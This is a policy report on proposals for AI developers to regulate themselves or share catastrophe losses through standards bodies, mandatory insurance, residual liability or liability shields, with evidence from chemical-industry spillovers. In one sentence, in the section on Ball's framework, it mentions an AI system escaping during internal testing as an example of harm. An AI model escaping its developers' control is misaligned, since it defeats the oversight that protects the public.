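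The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the companies' discussions began before September 12, when Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. They appear not to have launched it by early December, which is still within their timetable.

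The Standards Authority would set standards for how developers test models before release and report safety incidents, and for how outside auditors earn certification. Stan notes that its founders had not set out its enforcement powers, so it is unclear whether it could fine a member, delay a release or publish a bad result. The reports also don't describe any law behind it. Without legal backing, its harshest penalty would be expulsion, which would deter a developer only to the extent that it valued membership.

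Several important companies are not among the founders. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's proposal in July, but the September reports do not list Microsoft or Musk's xAI among the companies planning the body.

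| Plan | Government oversight | Who would be covered | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO (June) | A federal agency with a final veto | Any company with a frontier model | Binding rules, with no penalties specified |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Federal oversight | Any company whose models reach set benchmarks | None at first, later exclusion from the US market |
| Treasury-backed regulator (July) | The SEC | Developers of top models | Undecided |
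| Standards Authority (September) | None | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | Not yet public |

Developers have also continued to make looser promises. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "human-centred" AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI for the government, offered to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards but said it did not want to mandate requirements.

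### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members use it to support safety research, develop good practice and share information about threats. It is self-regulation without industry enforcement, because the Forum does not inspect or punish its members.

A new body could build on the Forum's work, and Google's paper names the Forum's guidelines as one possible source for FARO's rules. The Standards Authority would add a common standard for tests and incident reports, and licensed auditors to check them, both of which the Forum lacks. But it would start with narrower industry support. Meta joined the Forum, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has reportedly lobbied against the new body. This may mean companies are more willing to join an organisation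 that cannot penalise them, although Zuckerberg could have had other reasons.

### Which conditions the proposals depend on

Google and Hassabis justify their plans by the danger to the public and to national security, and neither argues that an accident at one developer would damage the rest. But the events of June suggest one way the developers share a fate. Anthropic's models alarmed officials, and OpenAI then had to restrict its own launch. The harm spread through the government's reaction rather than through frightened customers, much as every nuclear utility faced the threat of regulation. This is weak evidence, though, because there had been no accident and OpenAI was able to release its model to the public within weeks.

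The supervised plans need little shared fate because the law would eventually replace it. If an AI model must pass a test before anyone can sell it in the United States, its developer has a strong reason to be careful whatever happens to rivals. In the six-firm model, the race raised the necessary penalty to at least $4.3 billion. Exclusion from the American market could plausibly cost a developer that much, but a fine from a trade body almost certainly would not. The Standards Authority can't threaten exclusion, so its members would need to care a great deal about each other's accidents, or about the chance that Congress will act if they fail.

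The plans would cover only the few companies at the frontier, so none needs many firms to take part. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities working below the frontier.

Although stable technology is one of the conditions for self-regulation, supporters cite the speed of change in AI as a reason to prefer an industry body, because it can hire people who understand the newest systems and rewrite its tests faster than an agency can rewrite its rules. Google's procedural audits also avoid part of the difficulty, since a developer's procedures can stay the same while its models change. However, such an audit can only show that a company did what it promised, not that the promise was enough to make the model safe.

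Hassabis describes the developers as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race", and says that the field is not giving itself the time it needs. He argues that this race makes a common body necessary, because such a body could arrange a slowdown that no developer would risk alone. Critics cite the same race as evidence that developers will not restrain one another.

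### Whether developers would protect the public

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, evaluates efforts to regulate frontier AI by whether they would lead the labs to make decisions with the public in mind. Self-regulation could fail this test even if the industry met all three conditions, because firms with a shared fate can still ignore harm to outsiders.

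Wheeler has also argued that competition defeats voluntary restraint. In 2024, he and Blair Levin warned in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* of a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners for profit and leave society to pay for the damage. They commended self-regulation such as the 2020 Rome Call for AI Ethics, whose signatories include Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican, but wanted an enforceable agreement on safety standards that would apply to every company. In terms of the shared-fate argument, Wheeler and Levin think the gain from cutting corners is larger than any loss the companies share.

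Supporters of a supervised body can accept most of this. Hassabis also wants the tests to become compulsory for every frontier model, including foreign and open-weight ones, so a careless developer could not undercut a careful one in the American market. Google would put independent directors on the board and leave the veto to a federal agency. But neither reply works for the Standards Authority, which, according to the reports, has no agency above it and no power over companies that stay out.

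The defence of self-regulation without that support comes from outside the labs. City Journal, a policy magazine, calls self-regulation the path with "the best prospect for sensible measures". It argues that important technologies always become political, as the railroads did in the nineteenth century, and cites a poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans could not say which party had the better plan for AI. The claim is partly about what is achievable, and the failure of the executive order is some evidence for it. A weak self-regulatory body may do more good than a strong agency that Congress never approves, but it may also do harm if legislators decide that the problem is already being handled.

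### Whether the leading firms would protect themselves

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, uses lessons from banking to argue in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) that self-regulatory organisations could be "a piece of the AI regulation puzzle" but should never be all of it. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. He thinks the small number of firms matters mainly because it makes it easy for them to write rules that suit themselves. His case does not depend on AI developers failing to meet a condition for self-regulation.

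Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller competitor, has the same worry. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that he agrees AI needs guardrails but questions who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which most start-ups and open-source developers lack. Even rules written in good faith could therefore favour the largest companies.

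The leading firms might also influence which dangers lawmakers regard as AI problems. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* argues that Google is helping to decide this by proposing that a special regulator handle the national-security risks of frontier models and that existing law cover most other harms.

Hassabis answers that the burden would fall only on those able to bear it. Models below the frontier would be exempt, any organisation could become a "Frontier Lab" by building a good enough model, and the designation would carry prestige. This addresses the concern about small firms that intend to stay small, but it is less reassuring for a challenger that catches up, which would have to pass tests that established labs helped to design. Hassabis would reduce the established labs' influence by having the body develop its own tests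 over time and by giving outside experts most of the seats on its board.

Steele and the developers also draw different conclusions from FINRA. The developers cite it to show that an industry can pay for and staff its own regulator. But FINRA works under the SEC, and the companies have now proposed a similar private body without a public regulator above it. On Steele's view, this omits the broader framework that a self-regulatory organisation should supplement.

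### Whether a private body could enforce anything

Bill Gates and Nick Clegg joined the critics in the days around the September reports. Stan writes that Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that Clegg, a former senior Meta executive, criticised self-policing at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam. Both object in general to leaving enforcement with the labs, and neither identifies a particular one of the three conditions as missing. Gates's position would be compatible with a strong shared fate, since a self-regulatory body can be useful without being sufficient. Supporters of the July plans would agree with him, as they too wanted the government involved.

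Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), three specialists who are open to a FINRA-style body, offer a more detailed criticism in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They compare industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 crisis. FINRA guards against this by having more public governors than industry ones. But Nguyen and her colleagues report concerns that such a board can drift from the public's priorities as its public members acquire conflicts of interest. They would go further and bar AI companies from funding the work of defining what "safe" means, though the companies could pay for shared testing equipment.

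Access may be a bigger problem than money. Outside evaluators now examine a model with its developer's permission, under a confidentiality agreement that covers a single release. Inspectors who depend on that permission will miss more, so the penalties would have to be larger. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit funding and access for several years at a time, including access to unreleased models they use internally, so that the companies cannot quietly withdraw either.

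They also doubt that anyone yet knows how to measure what needs measuring. Models soon reach top scores on the available tests, and a system can change after it has passed. This restates the condition that the technology be stable, but they do not think it rules out an industry body. They recommend that the body certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and that it acknowledge that its early verdicts are provisional. Google's plan for annual procedural audits would partly meet this recommendation.

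National security poses a problem that FINRA and INPO never faced in this form. A test that shows how a model could help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous information, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. OpenAI's June blueprint lists things that only the federal government can provide, such as classified intelligence and secure computing environments. The Standards Authority would have to arrange some access to these or do without them. The companies' August agreement with the White House may help, but it is hard to tell because the agreement is secret.

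Other critics reject any arrangement that a legislature has not made binding. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that standards must be mandatory and that government must have final authority over them, partly because developers have backslid on earlier commitments. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that many Americans do not trust AI, and that only swift action by Congress can change that. If they are right, self-policing would do little to repair the developers' common reputation, which is the main benefit a shared-fate industry seeks from it.

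### Whether a government agency would do better

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the critics expect too much of government. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he cites *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision that left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. The president could therefore fire whoever ran an AI regulator. The argument also weakens the case for a supervised body, since the president could fire the official supervising it too.

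Gadinis adds that companies have built more than their critics acknowledge. Every major lab publishes a safety framework listing the model abilities that would stop a launch. Microsoft's internal reviewers of sensitive uses have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and once refused to allow real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. Independent evaluators have tested unreleased models at several labs. Gadinis also says the European Union's AI Act largely copied systems the firms had already set up.

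Yet Gadinis agrees with the critics that nobody independent checks whether a company did what it said it would. OpenAI designed its non-profit board as a check on its chief executive, and the board failed when it tried to act as one. Gadinis proposes that an independent board write a standard and that a corps of auditors verify that each lab meets it.

His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession set up an international committee in London to write accounting standards, and ran it for a quarter of a century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the committee became a board whose full-time members left their firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. In 2009 securities regulators gained a veto over the board's membership, but not over its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

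The history of accounting standards supports both sides. A private body, not a government, wrote rules that much of the world trusts. But that body became independent only after the SEC used its leverage to demand it, and companies follow its standards because governments require them to. The Standards Authority would begin roughly where the accountants were in 1973, and nobody in Washington has yet offered to take on the SEC's role.

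### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as who ought to decide which harms matter. The rest depends on questions that evidence could help to settle:

- **Spillover.** Supporters of an unsupervised body need an accident at one developer to hurt its rivals, through new laws or lost trust. If customers simply move to a competitor, the rivals have little reason to enforce anything.
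- **Numbers.** A few developers can meet in one room and watch each other closely. They may also find it easier to excuse one another and to keep newcomers out.
- **Change.** Supporters believe that expert staff can update tests as fast as the models improve. Sceptics doubt that a test result stays valid long enough to justify a penalty.
- **The race.** Hassabis thinks a common body could slow all the leading developers together, while Wheeler and Levin expect companies to cut corners unless someone can compel them not to.
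- **The role of government.** The founders of the Standards Authority are proceeding as though a private body can do useful work before any law supports it. Most of their critics, and the developers' own earlier proposals, put the government behind the body in some form.

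## Proposals to create a shared fate by law

Supporters and critics of self-regulation mostly disagree about whether AI developers already have good reason to police one another. A third position is that they have too little reason now, but a law could give them one or make one unnecessary. Four writers have proposed ways to do this. Mark Thomas would require every frontier developer to join a body with binding rules. Benjamin Gil Friedman, Cristian Trout and Dean Ball would each give developers something to lose together.

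### Binding rules for every developer

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026), then a student at Harvard Law School, calls on Congress to create a supervised SRO for AI, modelled on FINRA, and to make membership compulsory. Anthropic had dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI had cut the time it spent testing models before release. Thomas concluded that developers would keep giving up safety unless something bound them all.

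FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 competing brokerage firms. It examines their operations, investigates suspected violations, and can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently bar it. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA can change its rules quickly. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major revisions often take a few months.

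Firms obey FINRA because the law forbids them to trade securities without belonging to it, so expulsion can put a firm out of the industry, as the Cato Institute points out. The system does not depend on a shared accident risk, since customers cheated by one broker can move to another. FINRA therefore shows that a private body can discipline fierce competitors without a common danger, provided that the law requires them to belong to it.

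The AI body would have perhaps a dozen members. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, July 2026) would at first base membership on the same computing threshold as Google's plan. Examiners would audit how each developer chose its data, trained its models and monitored them after release. Even models for internal use would have to pass safety tests. If a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, for example, its developer would have to submit further results before release. Under the April plan, the body could suspend the model and fine a developer that released it anyway. The July plan mostly leaves suspensions and large fines to the government supervisor, while the body imposes lighter penalties such as extra testing.

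Losing the right to sell a leading model might deter a developer even in a race, as might exclusion from the market under Hassabis's plan. Compulsory rules would also assure a careful developer that its rivals had to run the same tests. Thomas writes that no lab would then suffer for investing in safety, but this is true only if examiners can detect lapses, because a developer that secretly neglects safety would still get ahead. His design doesn't need shared fate or a large membership, but it still needs examiners who can recognise unsafe practice as the technology changes.

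The main objection is that a dozen powerful members might go easy on one another. Thomas answers that developers want their rivals inspected. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one will gain when the body enforces it. He also thinks a dozen firms are easier to watch than the thousands among which Bernard Madoff hid his fraud. His answer is only partly convincing, because firms that each dislike a different rule could agree to leave them all unenforced. FINRA's predecessor had a similar scandal in 1994, over Nasdaq dealers who kept their margins wide by avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar.

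Thomas's proposal has a stronger safeguard, the supervisor, which could ask the body to write a rule by a deadline and write its own if the result was inadequate. It could also punish the body for neglecting enforcement, or act against a developer directly. Members would then have a reason to police one another before the government did.

The Cato Institute doubts that this division of labour would last. In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC ready to step in. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun behind the door. After the exchanges failed to police themselves adequately, Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975, and the agency has since taken over more and more of the important decisions. Cato would prefer to have several specialised evaluation bodies, each under an agency that knows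 its field, and to leave coercive decisions to the government.

Such a drift need not weaken the developers' incentives, since a fine costs them as much whether an agency or a private body imposes it. But oversight would become slower and less expert. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, and notes that Congress could let an agency pay that much but does not.

A developer could not avoid the rules by refusing to join. Foreign companies would have to follow them without having a vote, and cloud providers could not offer a closed foreign model until the body had certified it. Businesses could deploy an open-weight model only if the supervisor had tested and registered it. Thomas concedes that determined individuals would get around these controls, but he expects the controls to cover most business use, which accounts for most of the volume of use.

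### Making rivals pay for one another's disasters

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025), a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes creating a shared fate directly. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. He borrows the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies cover the obligations of an insurer that fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

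Suppose an accident does $100 billion of damage and the responsible developer can pay only $40 billion. Three rivals, with risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, divide the remaining $60 billion in those proportions. The last column shows the increase in each firm's expected loss if the responsible developer cuts safety and raises the chance of this accident by one percentage point. All the figures are assumptions.

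| Developer | Risk score | Payment after the accident | Expected cost of the safety cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible developer | Not used | $40 billion | $400 million |
| Largest rival | 50 | $30 billion | $300 million |
| Middle rival | 30 | $18 billion | $180 million |
| Smallest rival | 20 | $12 billion | $120 million |

The scheme would shift the $60 billion loss from the victims to the rivals. Together, the rivals would then expect to lose $600 million from the safety cut, which gives them a reason to prevent it. But the responsible developer still expects to pay only $400 million. If the cut saves that developer $500 million, it gains $100 million with or without the law. As in the six-firm model, the larger spillover makes the responsible firm more careful only if the rivals intervene.

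The scheme also does not need many firms, because the unpaid damages come to $60 billion whether three rivals share them or thirty. With three rivals, the largest could profitably pay for all the inspections itself if they prevented the cut and cost less than $300 million. With thirty equal rivals, each would have only $20 million at stake and more reason to leave the inspections to the others. However, a small industry has less money in total to pay victims, and one very large bill could bankrupt the rivals too.

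The rivals would still need some power over the reckless firm. Friedman expects developers to negotiate safety agreements with outside audits, share tools that make models safer, or insure one another, as many large American law firms do. He would add an antitrust exemption if necessary. But he doesn't say what would make a reckless developer sign. In the example, a penalty would have to be at least $200 million to deter the cut if inspectors caught half of all cuts. If a race made the cut worth another $2 billion, the penalty would have to be at least $4.2 billion. Thomas objects that the firms would in effect build an SRO through private bargaining, without public participation.

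Friedman's defence is mostly about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. His simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible firm has used up everything it has. In the example, the firm then pays as much as it would if its rivals weren't liable. If the rivals had to start paying after $20 billion instead of $40 billion, the firm's expected cost from the safety cut would fall to $200 million, and it would be more tempted to make the cut.

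Yet Friedman sees a case for helping earlier, since a bankrupt developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or its staff and technology might pass to a less careful company. The rivals' money could then be a loan to the firm. He also relies on the risk-based shares to keep firms careful. In the example, the largest rival would pay $20 billion instead of $30 billion if it halved its score. But computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a developer is. Unless the formula also measured precautions, a firm could reduce its share by shrinking but not by becoming safer.

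#### Would the rivals speak up?

Before an accident, a rival that discovers a dangerous fault in another developer's system has good reason to get it fixed. But it also has good reason not to warn the public, because a warning could later help victims prove that the developer had been careless.

Under Friedman's scheme, the rivals have more reason to hide evidence after an accident than to reveal it. Suppose the largest rival has a document that would persuade a court to hold the responsible developer liable. Today, publishing it would cost the rival little and might win it some customers. Under the scheme, publishing it could cost the rival $30 billion. All four developers would be better off if the court never saw the evidence, and the victims would lose up to $100 billion in compensation.

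This has happened in cyber insurance. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that after some incidents, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the policyholder, because the findings might have become evidence of negligence. The insurers reduced the risk of a lawsuit, but the companies learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

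Friedman's scheme would therefore need a legal duty to report incidents and protection for employees who disclose them. Liability without proof of fault would also help, because developers would gain less by hiding carelessness. They could still gain by hiding that an AI system had caused the damage. Friedman warns that the scheme loses its force if courts rarely find developers liable, which also gives the whole industry a reason to lobby for weak liability laws.

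*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares the scheme to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners share the cost of a major accident. But the Act did not lead the utilities to create INPO. Until the accident at Three Mile Island, they may have thought they would probably never have to pay, and AI developers might reason the same way.

### An insurer that the developers own

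Trout proposes that developers share losses through insurance. The government would require each of the few frontier companies to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Policies would have to cover attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, failures of critical infrastructure, and widespread harm from AI agents. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though he says that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

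A developer could not satisfy the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary, known as a pure captive. Companies as large as Google and Microsoft already have captives, and Trout thinks these would do little to make their owners more careful. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell that much cover. From his conversations with them, Trout expects a few to offer policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout. He thinks the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million.

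Developers have already reached the limits of the insurance market. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in October that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Its insurance did not pay the full amount of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a far smaller loss than the disasters Trout has in mind. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also calls for government action to build up the insurance market.

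Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned by the developers, like the nuclear utilities' NEIL. Developers would pay premiums based on their risk and activity, and the mutual would return any surplus. It could borrow their engineers as inspectors and pay for safety research that no single company would fund. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, makes a similar case and proposes that the mutual organise peer review of incidents. If the developers failed to form a mutual, the government could require insurance companies to cover them through a joint pool, at a higher price.

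Trout thinks the developers already share a fate but free ride on one another's precautions. A mutual insurer gives them one inspector that they all pay for. It does not need many members, and Trout wants coverage concentrated on a few developers so that the insurer can afford to study each of them closely.

If six equal members had to replenish the mutual after a $2 billion claim, each would pay about $330 million, which is modest compared with the billions at stake in the example of Friedman's scheme. A safety cut might not raise the developer's premium much either. In the six-firm model, a cut adds one percentage point to the risk of an accident, which adds $20 million to the mutual's expected claims on a $2 billion policy. Even a perfectly calculated premium would rise by only $20 million, while the cut saves the developer $200 million.

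The mutual's main power would be to refuse cover, because the mandate would make it unlawful for a developer to operate without it. The mutual could therefore insist on precautions that the premium alone would not induce. Trout notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that antitrust law would stop it from excluding a company arbitrarily, so it would need defensible safety grounds for a refusal. The joint pool could raise the same antitrust problem.

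The best-developed objection is in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), by a law professor and a specialist in cyber policy. It draws on the history of cyber insurance. In 2012 American officials hoped that cyber insurers would identify the best defences and reward companies for adopting them. But most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but not whether it used it well. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then took them by surprise. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risks to be even harder for insurers to assess, because the data are scarce, soon out of date, and held by companies with reasons to hide failures.

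Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to tell one developer's precautions from another's, but replies that even a crude premium would rise with the scale of a company's activity and so discourage reckless expansion. Insurers can also require particular precautions before they sell a policy, as cyber insurers now do with multi-factor authentication, and they can test AI systems far more cheaply than nuclear reactors. He adds that nuclear insurers once estimated the frequency of serious accidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which proved much more accurate than the government's estimate of one in 20,000. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare danger, but weaker evidence that they can price one that, unlike the danger from reactors, changes every few months.

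Trout identifies another problem with his proposal. If courts judge carelessness by comparing a company with normal practice in its industry, an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit claims by keeping that practice undemanding. The insurer would help the worst developers catch up but might resist anything that raised the standard for everyone. Trout therefore proposes holding developers liable whether or not they were careless.

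Weil, a law professor who also favours compulsory insurance, adds that an insurer has little reason to study disasters far larger than it could pay for, because it has no more at stake in them than a paid auditor. He thinks compulsory insurance would still make them less likely, because the security and monitoring that prevent ordinary losses also help to prevent the worst ones. But he would keep public oversight of extreme risks and make insurers liable for false risk assessments. Thomas is more sceptical, pointing out that insurance and direct regulation had both failed to prevent Three Mile Island.

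### A liability shield that members can lose together

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they join a private standards body. A government commission would license several of these bodies, and each developer could choose one. The body would set safety standards and audit its members every year. Victims could not sue a certified developer for harm that someone else caused by misusing its models. The protection would not apply to developers that were reckless or deceitful, or to harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as a system escaping during internal testing.

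Several bodies could easily end up competing to be lenient. Ball proposes collective punishment to prevent this. Suppose two developers both join the body with the reputation for being easiest. One of them then releases a poorly overseen model that causes a major disaster, and the commission finds the body negligent and revokes its licence. Both developers lose their shields, including the one that did nothing wrong. If they foresee this, both should prefer a stricter body and take an interest in how it treats the other developer.

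The members of this body share a fate even if customers and politicians do not blame the whole industry for an accident. The size of the threat depends on the lawsuits that the shield prevents. If a developer expects to face few lawsuits, or to win them, it has little to lose. A developer that fears ruinous claims has much more to lose, but it also gains more from the shield, which leaves victims to bear part of the losses from misuse.

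Thomas objects that some of these bodies would be small, because Ball wants room for specialists in, for example, robotics or open-weight models. A body with two or three members would exert little peer pressure. Thomas suggests a minimum membership, but thinks this would turn each body into something close to an SRO without the public supervision. Ball's design, published a year before the objection, contains a partial reply. The body can withdraw a careless member's shield without help from the other members, and the commission checks the body however small it is.

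The objection holds for a body with a single member, which has no peers. With three members, peer pressure could be quite strong. Each would lose its whole shield if the body failed, however many others belonged, and each could see what the others were doing more easily than in a larger body. If one body certified every leading developer, the commission could punish the body only by stripping the whole industry of protection, and might well hesitate to do so. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt instrument and would keep it for serious misconduct.

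The ability to switch bodies may be a greater weakness. A careful developer that notices trouble at its body can press for reform or move to another body before the commission acts, and moving is likely to be easier. That would leave behind the careless members, who have the least interest in reform, and free the careful developer from the shared fate that was supposed to make it an enforcer. A waiting period, or continued responsibility for failures that began while the developer was a member, might prevent this.

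Weil sees a conflict of interest too, since developers would choose and pay the bodies that certify them. Like Nguyen and her colleagues, he cites the credit-rating agencies as a warning. Ball would rely on the commission to catch lenient bodies. Weil replies that the commission could second-guess their technical judgments only if it had the expertise that the private bodies were meant to supply.

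Legislators have taken up parts of this idea. California's SB 813, which offered a liability shield in exchange for certification, failed in 2026. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five private verifiers. Their approval would help a company in court but would not protect it completely. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

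### How the incentives differ

| Design | What is shared | Who monitors | Who punishes | What happens if a firm stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's supervised SRO | Rules, but not losses | The SRO's examiners, with a government supervisor behind them | The SRO and the supervisor | It cannot lawfully opt out, and outsiders must meet the rules to reach the US market |
| Friedman's residual liability | Damages that the responsible firm cannot pay | Rival developers | Courts make firms pay, while rivals can punish only through agreements | It cannot opt out, because the law covers every frontier developer |
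| Trout's insurance mandate | The mutual's claims and safety costs | The mutual's inspectors | The mutual, through premiums, conditions and refusal of cover | It needs cover from another qualifying insurer or the compulsory pool, and cannot insure itself |
| Ball's private bodies | A shield against lawsuits over misuse | The private body, which the commission audits | The body can remove one firm's shield, and the commission can remove everyone's | It faces ordinary liability |

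The designs would have very different effects on a developer that does not believe in the danger. If the largest rival in Friedman's example puts the chance of the disaster at one in a million, it expects to lose only $30,000 and will hardly bother to inspect anyone. Trout's mandate would make it pay a yearly premium based on the insurer's view of the risk, not its own. Thomas's examiners could penalise it before any accident, whatever it believed.

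The designs could also work together. Friedman suggests adding residual liability on top of catastrophe insurance. In his scheme's example, a $2 billion policy would reduce the rivals' bill only from $60 billion to $58 billion, so they would still have plenty of reason to watch the responsible developer. Through the mutual, they could also send inspectors and deny cover to a firm that refused to improve.

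Sharing losses makes rivals more willing to prevent an accident but less willing to expose one. Under Friedman's proposal, rivals would pay more if a court learned the truth. Under Trout's, members might have to replenish their mutual insurer, and under Ball's, they could lose their liability shields. Under Thomas's, members would lose nothing when examiners caught a competitor, and might gain customers. A developer that knew of a rival's violation would therefore be most likely to report it under Thomas's proposal, the only one of these that does not make developers share losses.

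## Whether shared fate has been enough in other industries

Friedman, Trout and Ball propose giving AI developers something to lose together because they expect this would lead firms to police one another. In several industries, firms already lose money when a rival has an accident, so their behaviour tests that expectation. The best evidence comes from the chemical industry, where researchers have measured how much firms lose from each other's accidents and what their joint safety programme achieved.

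### How much one firm's accident costs the others

Economists usually measure spillovers with share prices. If investors expect an accident at one company to lead to lost customers, lawsuits or stricter rules for its rivals, they pay less for the rivals' shares.

Barnett and King review several findings of this kind. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that when one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares fell by 1 percent. They found an even stronger effect among car makers, where General Motors lost more from a Ford or Chrysler recall than the company that issued it did. Hill and Schneeweis (1983) found that a portfolio of all electric utility shares lost value after Three Mile Island. Mitchell (1989) estimated that makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion after someone poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982.

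It is hard to see why General Motors would lose more than Ford from a Ford recall, since the recall should send some buyers to General Motors. The car figure may therefore reflect something besides a shared reputation. But the findings as a whole make it likely that spillovers are real and sometimes large. They also show that spillovers don't always lead an industry to police itself, since neither car makers nor drug makers run an inspectorate like INPO.

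### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. The company's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Insurers became warier of anything to do with chemicals, including operations that posed no danger to the public.

Barnett and King examined whether Bhopal had made chemical companies more vulnerable to one another's ordinary accidents. They studied 735 companies with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They found 359 possible accidents in news reports and kept 92, excluding those that injured nobody, those that coincided with other important company news, and Bhopal itself, because it was so extreme.

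Barnett and King used an event study, which estimates how a company's shares would have moved without the accident. For each company, they used about a year of earlier trading to see how its shares normally moved with the market. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2 percent when the market moves 1 percent, and the market rises 1 percent in the five days after a rival's accident. If the company's shares rise only 0.2 percent, the missing 1 percentage point is the estimated harm. Any one share price moves for many other reasons, but they had 30,751 pairings of a company with an accident, so unrelated news should largely cancel out.

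A company that had an accident lost about 1 percent of its value on average. Before Bhopal, other companies with plants in the same branch of the industry lost an average of about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of the industry's safety programme in late 1989, they lost about 1.1 percent, roughly as much as a company typically lost from its own accident, even though the average accident in the study injured only three or four workers. After the programme began, the other companies' losses were negligible.

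The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in Canada in 1985. The American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The industry badly needed to improve its reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and polls showed that people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies.

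*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the program worked. Members promised to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. A code might require a company to keep reducing its waste but let the company decide by how much. Each year a member assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a member but had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

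Barnett and King found that the programme's benefit depended on who had the accident. Before the programme began, accidents at the association's members hurt other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than accidents at non-members did. Afterwards this difference disappeared. But when another company had an accident, members were no better protected than non-members. Companies that stayed out therefore benefited from the programme without contributing to it.

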